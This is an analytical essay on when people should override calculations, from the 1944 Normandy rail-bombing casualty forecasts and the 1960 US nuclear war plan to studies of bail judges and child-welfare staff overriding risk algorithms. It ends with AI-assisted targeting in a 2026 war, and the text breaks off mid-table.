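In April and May 1944, British ministers argued about how many French and Belgian civilians the Allies should be willing to kill to help the Normandy landings succeed. Solly Zuckerman, a scientific adviser to the invasion's air commanders, had proposed bombing the railways that would carry German reinforcements, a proposal that became known as the Transportation Plan. The first forecasts were of 20,000 to 40,000 deaths, mostly among people the Allies were coming to liberate. The forecast soon fell by about two-thirds, but many ministers still did not want to go ahead.

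In 1960 General David Shoup, the head of the US Marine Corps, objected to a nuclear war plan that would have killed millions of people in China even if China had stayed out of the war. His objection was moral, so no forecast could have resolved it.

### Zuckerman's plan

Zuckerman was a zoologist known for his work on apes. Early in the war he studied the effects of bombs, and in 1943 he went to the Mediterranean to find out what Allied bombing had done to the enemy. His most important finding, as he described it in The New York Review of Books in 1990, was that bombing six railway centres between Naples and Palermo had nearly paralysed the rail network before the Allies landed in Sicily.

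Railways keep their engines, wagons and repair shops close together in a few large yards. A bomb that misses its target there may well hit something else useful, and fires spread among the wagons. According to *Bombing France* (Foucrier, 2020), Zuckerman expected that an army without trains would have to travel by road, which would take longer, use up fuel and vehicles, and expose the troops to air attack.

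In January 1944 Zuckerman applied this reasoning to France. He wanted the heavy bombers to spend three months attacking about 80 railway centres, mostly in France and Belgium. General Dwight Eisenhower, who commanded the invasion, and his deputy, Sir Arthur Tedder, supported him. They expected the attacks to slow the German divisions until the Allies were firmly ashore, but not to stop every train. At Salerno in Italy, four months earlier, German tanks had nearly driven an Allied landing force back into the sea.

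General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the American heavy bombers in Europe, proposed attacking Germany's synthetic oil plants instead. He argued that a shortage of fuel would weaken German forces on every front, and that German fighters would have to come up and defend the plants. Harris wanted to go on bombing German cities, and predicted that his crews could not hit railway yards accurately enough. Test raids on Trappes and Le Mans in March proved him wrong, according to Dodd and Knapp (2008), in *How many Frenchmen did you kill?*

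When the air commanders met on 25 March, Tedder pointed out that the Germans already had large stocks of fuel, so attacking oil would not help during the first few weeks ashore. Spaatz conceded that the effects would be slow. *SHAEF's Air Problems, January-June 1944*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, records that Eisenhower thought any reduction in German rail movement, "however small", would justify the plan if there was no better alternative. Like RAND's model of the bomber crews, this test gave no weight to the people who would die.

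### How the forecast fell

The Ministry of Home Security expected 80,000 to 160,000 casualties, a quarter of them deaths. On 5 April Cherwell estimated that about 50,000 tons of bombs might kill 40,000 people and injure 120,000. According to Ehrman (1956), in the British official *History of the Second World War*, Cherwell also thought the plan would probably fail. Churchill's Defence Committee allowed only raids that carried little risk to civilians and asked for better estimates.

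The next day, Zuckerman, Dewdney and Fisher (1944) produced new figures in *Estimates of civilian casualties to be expected as a result of attacks*. By 13 April the forecast was 10,500 killed and 5,500 seriously injured. The planners had removed two targets near Paris, where they expected especially heavy casualties, and added 15 in the south of France. They also decided that the earlier forecast had assumed too many bombs. Some of its data were also poor. The Zuckerman Archive's *Casualties to be expected in raids on railway targets in occupied territory* (1944) shows that officials had judged the danger at 26 targets as if Bomber Command would attack them, although the planners had assigned those targets to an American air force.

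Zuckerman had an obvious interest in a lower number, but the early raids supported him. Bombing killed about 1,103 people at the first nine railway centres, compared with a revised forecast of 2,540. The Zuckerman Archive's *Casualties among French civilians resulting from rail centre attacks* (1944) describes a later check against French civil defence records. The check found that casualties were 46 per cent of the number expected, partly because many people had moved away.

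The final toll was higher than these results suggested. Dodd and Knapp add up the deaths in one historian's accounts of separate raids and get just under 11,000, but their total leaves out targets south of Lyon and Saint-Étienne. An American raid on Marseille on 27 May killed 1,752 people, which alone would bring the total to about 12,700. Foucrier gives 12,000 to 15,000 killed and 20,000 seriously injured. Either the wartime check missed many deaths or its estimate allowed for more bombs than the April forecast did.

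The April forecast was therefore fairly close on deaths, but partly by luck. The Allies dropped 63,635 tons of bombs on the railway targets before the landings, more than Cherwell had assumed. He went wrong by overestimating how many people each ton would kill. His figures implied four deaths for every five tons, but the actual rate was about one death for every five tons.

### What remained to argue about

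Much of the quarrel was about facts, and some of those questions had answers by early May:

| Question | What critics of the plan expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Could bombers hit the yards at night? | Harris said no | They usually could, though many bombs still hit homes |
| How many people would die? | 20,000 to 40,000 | About 12,000 to 15,000 |
| Would the French turn against the Allies? | Churchill feared an "unhealable breach" | There was local anger but no lasting breach |
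| Would the raids slow the Germans? | Cherwell and the intelligence staff doubted it | Rail traffic fell sharply, but historians disagree about the military effect |

On 27 April Cherwell suggested attacking only those railway targets where the raids would probably kill no more than 100 people each. Eisenhower replied that such a limit would "emasculate the whole plan". On 3 May the Defence Committee agreed instead to a limit of 10,000 deaths in total, which Tedder thought he could keep to. (Dodd and Knapp say that Tedder accepted the limit of 100 as well, but according to Ehrman the restrictions on individual targets lapsed two days later.)

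The two sides now forecast roughly the same number of deaths, but the War Cabinet was still unhappy. On 7 May Churchill wrote to President Roosevelt to ask his opinion, saying that the dead would be "a friendly people who have committed no crime against us", unlike the Germans. Roosevelt shared his distress, but refused to restrict the commanders in any way that they thought might endanger the landings or get more soldiers killed, and Churchill dropped the matter.

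A simple calculation shows what the new forecast could and could not settle. Suppose that a failed invasion would cost L more lives than a successful one, that the bombing raises the chance of success by p, and that it kills C civilians. If someone gives each of those civilians w times the weight of the other lives at stake, the bombing is worthwhile when

p × L > w × C.

If L is 100,000, the bombing has to raise the chance of success by at least this many percentage points:

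| Civilians killed | Each counts half as much | Each counts equally | Each counts twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 10 | 20 |

Cutting the forecast by three-quarters makes the plan much easier to justify, whatever weight someone gives French civilians. But if everyone agrees that the bombing would raise the chance of success by eight percentage points and kill 10,000 people, someone who counts the civilians equally should reject it, and someone who gives them half the weight should accept it. A minister might give them less weight because he owed more to his own country's soldiers, or more weight because the Allies would be killing them directly and the civilians had not agreed to take the risk.

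Nobody in 1944 seems to have done this calculation, and the dispute remained partly about facts as well as values. Churchill told Roosevelt that he still doubted the plan was the best use of the bombers, and that the War Cabinet wondered whether other methods might work almost as well. If he had been sure that the landings would fail without it, he might have accepted many more deaths, but more evidence would not have settled how much weight he should give French lives.

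### Did the bombing delay the Germans?

By the beginning of June, rail traffic in France had fallen by about half. Ehrman puts the drop between northern France and Germany at about 70 per cent. Many German troops had to leave their trains near Paris or even at Metz, and Allied aircraft then made daylight road travel dangerous. When the Allies reached Brussels in September, they found German charts of railway movements that Zuckerman thought settled the argument in his favour.

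A fall in total traffic can exaggerate the military effect, because the Germans could cancel civilian trains first. If a line carries 100 trains a day, 30 of them military, the Germans can lose half the traffic without cancelling any military trains. In April the intelligence staff had argued for this reason that the French railways had enough spare capacity for Germany's essential needs. By late May hardly anything except German military supplies was moving by train across northern France. The Germans had therefore used up most of that spare capacity, so further attacks would probably affect the army directly.

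Foucrier is more sceptical. He points out that four years of occupation had already worn out the railways, and that a German quartermaster, Colonel Eberhard Finckh, moved supplies along the Seine by boat. Allied deception also kept many of the best German troops near Calais until late July, so they were not trying to reach Normandy. The Allies bombed bridges and trains shortly before the landings, so it is hard to say how much of the delay came from the raids on railway yards.

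The bombing probably slowed German reinforcements and supplies, but nobody has shown that the landings would have failed without it. A smaller campaign that left out the targets most dangerous to civilians might have achieved nearly as much. Marseille, where the deadliest raid took place, is more than 400 miles from the Normandy beaches.

### Shoup and the nuclear war plan

In 1960 the United States combined its commands' separate nuclear strike plans into one, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP). Its only option, if nuclear war with the Soviet Union began, was to launch all US strategic nuclear forces at a list of targets that included Chinese cities (Nautilus Institute, 2015). A plan issued by CINCPAC (1961), the American commander in the Pacific, lists destroying the nuclear forces of the "Sino-Soviet Bloc" as one objective. China did not test a nuclear weapon until 1964.

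The planners set a required probability of damage for their targets, and assigned enough weapons to reach it. If each weapon has a 60 per cent chance of destroying a target, the chance that at least one of n weapons will do so is

1 − 0.4ⁿ.

The probability is 84 per cent with two weapons and 94 per cent with three, so a requirement of 90 per cent means sending three. The third weapon adds only ten percentage points but may kill many more people, particularly through fallout. A planner whose only aim is to reach the required probability has no reason to take those extra deaths into account.

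Fred Kaplan describes Shoup's objection in *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983). At a December 1960 briefing, Shoup asked whether the planners could leave China out if it was not fighting. General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, replied that he hoped nobody would think of it, because it would "really screw up the plan". Shoup later said that a plan to kill millions of Chinese when it wasn't even their war was not a good plan and was "not the American way".

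John Rubel, a Pentagon official who was there, tells a similar story in *Doomsday Delayed* (2008), but in his version Shoup speaks of 300 million Chinese. Both accounts rely on memory, so the exact words are uncertain. The substance is better supported. Early in 1961 Shoup complained in writing that the plan made no distinction between communist countries that were at war with the United States and those that were not, and the surviving descriptions of the plan support his complaint.

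Shoup thought the United States had no right to kill the people of a country that was not fighting it. His objection did not depend on the probability of destroying a target there, and it would have been the same for 3 million Chinese deaths as for 300 million. A better model would not have answered it, even if the model had predicted the number of deaths more accurately or shown that fewer weapons would do.

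Whether China would join the war was a factual question that did matter. China and the Soviet Union were formally allies, although they had quarrelled openly that year. Evidence that China was sure to fight would have made Shoup's case less important in practice. But Shoup was asking what would happen if China stayed out. The plan had no provision for that, and a better estimate of China's intentions would not have removed the need to change it.

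Power may have had partly practical reasons for his reply. The planners had timed thousands of flights and explosions so that American bombers would not destroy one another, and removing a country from the schedule at short notice would have been difficult. But the planners had created that difficulty by treating the communist countries as a single enemy. Shoup could only object, and the other chiefs of staff accepted the plan. Its successor, which the Kennedy administration introduced in 1962, gave the president the option of sparing China.

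### Setting a limit in advance

American commanders later began to decide before a war how many likely civilian deaths would mean a strike needed a senior official's approval. Michael Gordon reported in *The New York Times* that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, commanders needed the approval of the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, for any air strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes, and he approved them all.

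To produce the estimate, analysts identify the buildings that a weapon might damage and work out how many people are likely to be inside. In simplified form,

expected casualties = area affected × people per unit of area × share of them harmed.

Suppose a strike would affect 1,000 square metres of housing and harm half the people there. If there are three people per 100 square metres during the day, the estimate is 15 casualties. If there are eight at night, it is 40. With a threshold of 30, a local commander could order the strike by day but would need higher approval at night. The threshold makes the commander consider waiting until morning, which might save 25 people.

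The threshold determines who decides on a strike, regardless of whether a person or AI software proposed the target. It does not depend on what the strike would achieve, so it cannot be used to judge whether the strike is worthwhile. A strike that would kill 29 people to destroy an empty truck falls below the threshold, but one that would kill 31 to stop a massacre does not.

The estimate can also look more certain than it is. An expected 15 deaths might mean that analysts are confident between 12 and 18 people will die, or that the building is probably empty but may be sheltering 150 people. The American method does not account for stray bombs or passers-by nobody knew about. It also leaves out any civilian wrongly labelled as a fighter.

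A threshold for each strike does not limit the total. Local commanders could order 40 strikes with 29 expected deaths each, or 1,160 altogether, without asking anyone. Churchill's limit of 10,000 deaths capped the whole campaign but allowed a very high death toll at any one target. If the Allies had kept each of the 79 targets in Zuckerman's plan below 100 deaths, the total would have stayed below 7,900.

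Churchill's limit had another drawback. Ministers had meant it as a restraint, but Tedder made it sound like an allowance he was free to use up. Churchill sent him short notes asking how his "score" stood, and on 23 May Tedder reported 6,062 deaths and a "credit balance" of 3,938. Within a week the enemy's count of deaths had reached 10,776, and the bombing continued.

### Proportionality is not optimisation

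The law of armed conflict also requires commanders to weigh civilian deaths against military gains. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Lawyers call this the rule of proportionality. The United States never ratified the treaty, but it accepts the rule.

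The law forbids deliberate attacks on civilians whatever the benefit, so an analyst can't capture it in a score that subtracts some multiple of civilian deaths from the value of the target. Suppose killing 100 civilians on purpose would frighten an enemy into surrendering and save 1,000 lives. An analyst who only minimised deaths would recommend the attack, even though it would be a war crime.

An attack can also be lawful even if it is wasteful or worse than another plan. But commanders must take practical steps to reduce the danger to civilians. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least.

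The treaty also sets no ratio of civilian deaths to military advantage. A commander must make a reasonable judgement from the information available at the time, and two reasonable commanders may disagree about what is excessive. Lawyers can rule out the extremes, but people with different values will still disagree about the wide range of lawful choices that remain.

The law is clearer about nationality. Churchill objected to killing the French partly because they were friends, and he contrasted them with the Germans. Under the 1977 rule, German and French children count equally as civilians.

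### What "right" can mean

People who ask whether Eisenhower or Churchill was right may be asking whether he acted consistently with his own values. Roosevelt and Eisenhower put the success of the invasion and the lives of their troops first, and decided accordingly. The British government is harder to defend. In January 1943 it had allowed Bomber Command to devastate French ports to attack the U-boat bases there. That may have been consistent, because ministers thought the U-boats could defeat Britain. But the War Cabinet never debated the Allied bombing of Caen in July 1944, which killed about 2,000 people and, according to Dodd and Knapp, hindered the British advance by filling the streets with craters.

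Churchill had predicted this change. He told Roosevelt that once British and American soldiers were dying in large numbers, "a new proportion establishes itself in men's minds". French deaths would attract less blame after the landings, even though the lives lost would matter just as much. His concern was therefore partly about Allied relations with France, but he kept asking Tedder for the death toll, which suggests that the deaths themselves troubled him too.

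A decision can also be right in the sense of being lawful. The 1977 rule did not exist in 1944, but Britain had its own rules for bombing occupied countries. In October 1942 the government had ordered crews not to attack if they doubted their accuracy and a large error might seriously damage a populated area. Many of the railway raids would have been hard to justify under that rule. But the government could change its own policy, so its approval made the raids permissible by British standards, whether or not they were worth the deaths.

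The right decision might instead be whatever the person with the authority to make it chooses. By this standard, the Transportation Plan did well. Ministers questioned the experts, tested the forecasts against real raids and consulted their main ally before they gave way. Ehrman believed it was the only strategic question that went to the War Cabinet itself between August 1943 and September 1944. But Churchill referred the decision to Roosevelt, and Roosevelt left it to the commanders, who had the strongest reasons to put the invasion first.

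Authority also does not replace the consent of the people at risk. Eisenhower argued that nobody had a greater interest in the invasion's success than the French, because they were "now slaves". This was a reasonable guess about what many French people would have wanted, but the Allies could have asked their representatives. The Zuckerman Archive's *Minutes of the meeting held in the Defence Map Room on Thursday* (1944) records that on 13 April the Defence Committee invited Portal to seek the views of the French Committee of National Liberation, which led the Free French.

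French leaders disagreed about the bombing. General Koenig, who represented the French Committee of National Liberation at Eisenhower's headquarters, said that the French would accept twice the losses to be rid of the Germans. René Massigli, who handled the committee's foreign affairs, protested about inaccurate bombing and asked for a say in choosing the targets. The British chiefs of staff refused, and Churchill agreed with them because he did not want to let General de Gaulle interfere again. In Lille, which the Allies had just bombed, Cardinal Liénart begged "our old Allies" to stop fighting in this way. The Zuckerman Archive's *Bombing policy in connection with "Overlord"* (1944) shows that the Germans who controlled the radio had their own reasons for broadcasting his words, but the cardinal was speaking for people who lived near the railways, while Koenig was in London.

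The Allies warned civilians by leaflet and radio to move away from railway centres. The warnings gave some people a choice about the risk, and evacuation was one reason early casualties were lower than expected. Railway workers, and families with nowhere else to go, had much less choice. Shoup's objection is strongest by the standard of consent, because no one could have claimed that people in China would agree to die in a war between two other countries.

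## What measured overrides of algorithms show

Each wartime override happened once, and nobody can rerun it to see whether the commander was right. Courts and child-protection agencies make similar decisions thousands of times. Some record what an algorithm recommended, what the official did and what happened next, so researchers can measure how often officials override a recommendation and whether doing so helps.

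This evidence comes from outside the military. A bail judge deals with one defendant at a time, the law defines the judge's goal, and no enemy changes tactics in response. The algorithms are also much simpler than current AI systems, and most just combine facts such as age and past arrests into a score. But like Harris and the Admiralty, the officials have to decide whether they know something that the calculation leaves out.

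### How often people override

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the defendant until trial. Many courts give the judge a score that predicts whether the defendant will miss a hearing or commit another crime. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 of these decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode the algorithm in 18 per cent of cases.

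In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw an algorithm's recommendation in a random half of 1,891 cases. The judge chose between demanding cash bail and releasing the defendant without it. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. They examined what staff did when an algorithm marked a report as a "mandatory" investigation, which staff could drop only with a supervisor's approval.

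| Place | Recommendation | Share overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-Atlantic city | Release | 12% |
| Mid-Atlantic city | Detain | 54% |
| Dane County | No cash bail | 11% |
| Dane County | Cash bail | 48% |
| Allegheny County | Investigate ("mandatory") | 34% |

In both courts, judges rejected about half of the harsh recommendations but few of the lenient ones.

These rates do not show how much influence the algorithm had. The judge in Dane County disagreed with it in 30 per cent of cases without seeing its recommendation and in 24 per cent after seeing it, so most of the agreement would have happened anyway.

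### The outcomes nobody sees

When a judge jails someone the algorithm would have released, nobody finds out whether that person would have committed a crime. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

In the mid-Atlantic city, judges released 83 per cent of defendants, and 15.9 per cent of those released later missed a hearing or were arrested for a new crime. If the judges had released everyone, this misconduct rate could have been anywhere from 13 per cent to 30 per cent, depending on how many of the detained defendants would have misbehaved. Because of this uncertainty, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent.

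If released, detained defendants might have behaved differently from other defendants with the same score, because a judge may have detained them for something that the score leaves out, such as a threat to a witness.

Angelova and colleagues avoided the problem because the judge who hears a case depends on who is on duty. Among people arrested at about the same time, the assignment is close to random, so every judge sees a similar mix of defendants. Some judges release little more than 70 per cent of them and others more than 95 per cent. The lenient judges' cases therefore show what happens when courts release the kind of people whom strict judges detain.

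Suppose one judge releases 80 per cent of defendants and has a misconduct rate of 12 per cent, while another releases 90 per cent and has a rate of 13 per cent. This trend suggests that a judge who released everyone would have a rate of 14 per cent. Using data from all 62 judges, Angelova and colleagues estimated the actual rate at 14.7 per cent.

They then repeated the calculation for defendants with low scores. A judge who releases 80 per cent of defendants should be compared with an algorithm that releases the 80 per cent with the lowest scores, so the effect of the judge's discretion is

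judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate.

This measure depends only on whom a judge releases, not how many, so a judge who releases more people because he or she values liberty more does not look inaccurate.

### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

The misconduct rate among people the judges released was, on average, 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10 per cent did better. Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69 per cent did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random.

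The comparison with random release is the weaker result because it relies on an imprecise estimate. If 14.7 per cent of all defendants would have misbehaved, but 15.9 per cent of those released did, the rate among the detained would have been only about 9 per cent, and judges would have been jailing the safer people. But the 14.7 per cent estimate has a standard error of one point, which becomes about six points for the much smaller detained group. The detained defendants may have been just as risky as those released, or somewhat riskier.

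The comparison with the algorithm was more robust. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge, and assumed the best or worst about everyone else, at least 87 per cent of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

A judge who did one point worse than another in the first half of their cases did, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the second half, so luck does not explain the differences between judges. The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and had no more experience. Judges who had been police officers were less likely to be among the better ones.

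### Private information or noise

To find out why some judges did better, Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict the judges' decisions from the facts that the algorithm used. If judges usually detain people on probation, the model applies that habit every time. It cannot use anything else a judge noticed about a defendant. Judges who do better than this model are therefore probably using private information well, and those who do worse are probably adding noise.

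The better judges beat their model, and the weaker judges did worse than theirs. This was partly inevitable, because the researchers had already sorted the judges by performance. The models of the two groups performed almost equally well, which is more informative. Both groups used the recorded facts in much the same way, so the difference between the judges probably came from how they used everything else.

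The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither predicted misconduct well. They were also more willing to release people with aggravating factors, such as posing a threat to the community, even though these factors did predict misconduct. In a survey, the better judges put more weight than the weaker ones on mental health, drug use and money, and less on demographic facts such as race.

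*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes an older result that fits this explanation. In 2018 Kleinberg and colleagues found that a model trained to imitate judges would have reduced crime more than the judges did. If the judges' departures from their own habits were mostly good judgement, the model should have done worse.

Some of the noise came from judges' reactions to recent cases. After weaker judges handled the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, their release rate was 5.6 percentage points lower over the following four shifts, though the case had almost no bearing on the next defendant. The better judges hardly changed. Naval officers who remembered one disastrous convoy may have made the same mistake as the weaker judges.

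Judges also get poor feedback. They never learn what the people they detained would have done, and when police arrest a released defendant again, a different judge usually hears the case. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that ordinary people in one laboratory experiment predicted reoffending fairly well when the researchers told them immediately whether each prediction was right. In studies without such feedback, people did considerably worse. Poor feedback may be why more experienced judges were no better, though nobody has tested whether improving it would help them.

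### When the score was wrong

An accident in Allegheny County showed what people do when an algorithm uses wrong data. After the county introduced its child-welfare score in August 2016, a fault in the database queries turned some inputs into zeros, so staff sometimes saw scores that were too low or too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct scores and compared them with what the staff had seen and done.

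The scores ran from 1 to 20. Among reports that showed a score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher, but only about 30 per cent of the rest. The social workers who visited offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others. The staff seem to have picked out many of the families that needed help despite the misleading scores.

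They were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all reports marked as mandatory, and 57 per cent of those the algorithm should not have marked. The need for a supervisor's approval may have discouraged them from dropping these cases.

The staff could make better decisions than the score implied without noticing the fault. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the original records, which still contained the missing information. They had also learned to do the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both helped, and wonder whether staff who had always worked with the score would do as well.

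The study has a selective labels problem of its own. Social workers visited only the families that staff chose to investigate, so the figures on services do not measure how many children in need the staff missed.

### A randomised trial in child protection

Researchers cannot easily apply the method used for bail judges to hotline staff. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) points out that which staff take a call depends on the shift, and the kinds of calls vary with the time. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, solved this by randomising access to the algorithm's score.

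Grimon and Mills ran their trial in a Colorado county where teams of about five people met each morning to decide which reports to investigate. The trial covered 4,681 children. The teams could see an algorithm's score, from 1 to 20, for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years, but only for families chosen at random. Grimon and Mills then checked hospital records, which neither the teams nor the algorithm had used.

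Children whose teams could see the score had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A broader index of harm, which included emergencies and substance abuse, was 0.05 standard deviations lower. This second result is only just statistically significant, since chance would produce an effect this large about one time in 20 if the score made no difference.

The teams got better at choosing which families to investigate, though they did not investigate more families overall or more of those with high scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6 per cent when it had not. Teams that had seen the score also wrote more often in their notes about siblings, custody and what was new in the family's situation.

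Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams from piecing together a long family history, so they could concentrate on the new allegation, which the algorithm did not use. But they cannot rule out that showing the teams any number at all would have drawn their attention to the family's history.

There were good reasons not to follow the score mechanically. It predicted how much danger a child was in, not how much an investigation would help. Thirty per cent of the children with the highest score had been investigated in the previous year, and another visit to them might have achieved little. The law also required an investigation of some allegations, such as clear reports of sexual abuse, even if the family had no history and a low score.

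The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because that would have been illegal, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. They assumed that children investigated by the teams but not selected by the algorithm would have been no worse off without a visit. Even with this assumption in the algorithm's favour, teams that could see the score did slightly better at preventing harm, although the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial is good evidence that the teams' discretion did no harm, but weaker evidence that they did better than the algorithm would have done alone.

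### Why the findings conflict

Human discretion made bail decisions worse in the mid-Atlantic city. In Dane County, the judge was more accurate than the algorithm, and seeing its recommendations did not measurably change the judge's accuracy. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that a large language model did worse than the judge, but their paper is from 2024 and current models are much more capable.

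The results of the medical studies that Angelova and colleagues summarise are just as mixed. Abaluck and colleagues (2021) found that measurable differences between patients did not explain most departures from the guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Many doctors' choices were no better than random. But Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medication less often than other patients, perhaps because they know when an exception makes sense. Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that radiologists given an algorithm's predictions were no more accurate on average unless they were also given information about the patient's background.

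A 2024 review of 106 studies, cited in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026), found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The child-protection trial is an exception, if its estimates are right.

The results probably differ partly because the judges and the child-protection teams had different information. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city generally decided before the hearing, from a written report that listed everything the algorithm had used and a few other facts. The hearings usually lasted less than five minutes. The judges had little information that the algorithm lacked, and most used it badly. The child-protection teams had the allegation itself, which was often the most important fact in the case.

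The quality of the algorithm matters too. The Dane County algorithm recommended cash bail in 37 per cent of the cases where the judge could not see its advice, while the judge demanded it in 25 per cent. Many of the extra defendants for whom the algorithm recommended bail would have behaved well without it, so rejecting these recommendations was often correct.

People do not always resist when an algorithm changes for the worse. *Risk Assessment as Policy* describes a tool that advised American immigration officers whether to detain people. In June 2017 the tool stopped recommending release and began recommending detention for many more people. Yet officers became only slightly more likely to override it, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who chose release. Unlike the staff in Allegheny County, these officers faced a deliberate change, which they may have taken as an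 instruction.

### Could the judges have had different values?

Most of these studies score decisions by one outcome or a fixed set of outcomes, so they can count a disagreement about values as an error. Suppose a judge can release only one of two defendants. The first has a 30 per cent chance of missing a hearing and is the only parent of two small children. The second has a 20 per cent chance and no dependants. A judge who accepts both forecasts may still release the parent for the children's sake. Researchers who measured only missed hearings would count this as a bad prediction.

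Angelova and colleagues considered this possibility. The law in their city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so a judge who favours parents is failing to follow the law, even if the decision is consistent with the judge's own values. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm. When they grouped defendants by race, age, education or seriousness of charge, at least 74 per cent of judges did worse in every group.

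Different values are unlikely to explain why so many judges did badly. Judges might also have accepted more misconduct to treat racial groups more equally, but the roughly one third who produced smaller racial gaps than the algorithm tended to be the more accurate judges. Different values could still explain individual decisions, including the one about the parent.

Researchers can prove much less about judges' errors when they do not assume they know what the judges want. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Rambachan (2024), using other bail data and allowing for a wider range of goals, found that at least 20 per cent of judges made systematic prediction errors. This is a minimum, so it does not contradict the figure of 90 per cent.

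Ben-Michael and colleagues deal with values more directly by letting the weight on each kind of error vary. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which 20 of 100 defendants would miss a hearing if released without bail:

| | Judge | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants who must pay bail | 20 | 35 |
| Released without bail, would miss a hearing | 14 | 10 |
| Must pay bail, would have attended anyway | 14 | 25 |

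If an unnecessary demand for bail is w times as bad as a missed hearing, the judge's errors add up to 14 + 14w and the algorithm's to 10 + 25w. The algorithm is better only if w is less than 4/11, or about 0.36. People who accept all the numbers in the table can therefore disagree about which is better. Someone who thinks a missed hearing is five times as bad as unnecessary bail should prefer the algorithm, and someone who thinks it is twice as bad should prefer the judge.

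Officials also consider how a decision could hurt them personally. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they did not. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. Judges may have felt safer releasing someone when they could point to the recommendation if things went wrong.

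Elections had a similar effect in the other direction. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. The judges are unlikely to have trusted the algorithm more, or valued liberty differently, for such a short period.

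## Military AI decision support and the missing override

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, using AI-assisted software that suggests and ranks targets. They hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children.

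American officers had the authority to refuse that target, and none did. The bail judges rejected about half of the harsh recommendations they received, but no army publishes how often its officers reject targets suggested by software.

### What the systems recommend

The American system is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. It combines satellite images, sensor readings and other intelligence on a single display. Part of it runs on Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. While American planners prepared for the war, Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The software also drafts a legal justification for each strike, according to Air Force Times.

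Other accounts describe a smaller role for the language model. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The accounts may differ partly in wording, since a point of interest becomes a target only when someone nominates it.

Similar software can match weapons to targets. In a 2023 demonstration by Palantir, an operator asked how to deal with an enemy tank, and the program offered three options: an air strike, long-range artillery or a team with anti-tank missiles. The operator sent the options to a commander to choose from.

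In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former State Department official Steven Feldstein says that militaries mainly use these systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible. The systems do not calculate whether more strikes will win the war. American forces had struck 13,000 targets after a month, and by July their commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told Washington that the list was mostly exhausted. Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in late November. The software may have worked as its designers intended, but the number of targets struck was a poor measure of effectiveness, as enemy deaths had been in Vietnam.

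### Who approves a target

Cooper said in March that "humans will always make final decisions" about what to shoot and when. Under American procedure, staff nominate a target, legal advisers review it, and a commander approves it. The commander is usually a three-star general or admiral, but decisions on sensitive targets can go to someone more senior.

Summers (2026) explains in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that under British procedure, a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether they should. A lawful strike might still anger a country whose help is needed to end the war. Summers thinks Western armies cannot keep their present standard of oversight while choosing targets at machine speed, and wants governments to agree now which judgements people must make.

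Little public information exists about how long approval takes. In 2024 an American targeting officer told Bloomberg that he could sign off on up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That is 45 seconds for each target instead of two minutes. His sign-off may have been only one check in a longer process.

Faster review can let through more mistakes even if it also catches more. Suppose that 2 per cent of suggested targets are mistakes, and that an officer catches three-quarters of them when spending two minutes on each target, but only half when spending 45 seconds:

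| In one hour | Two minutes each | 45 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
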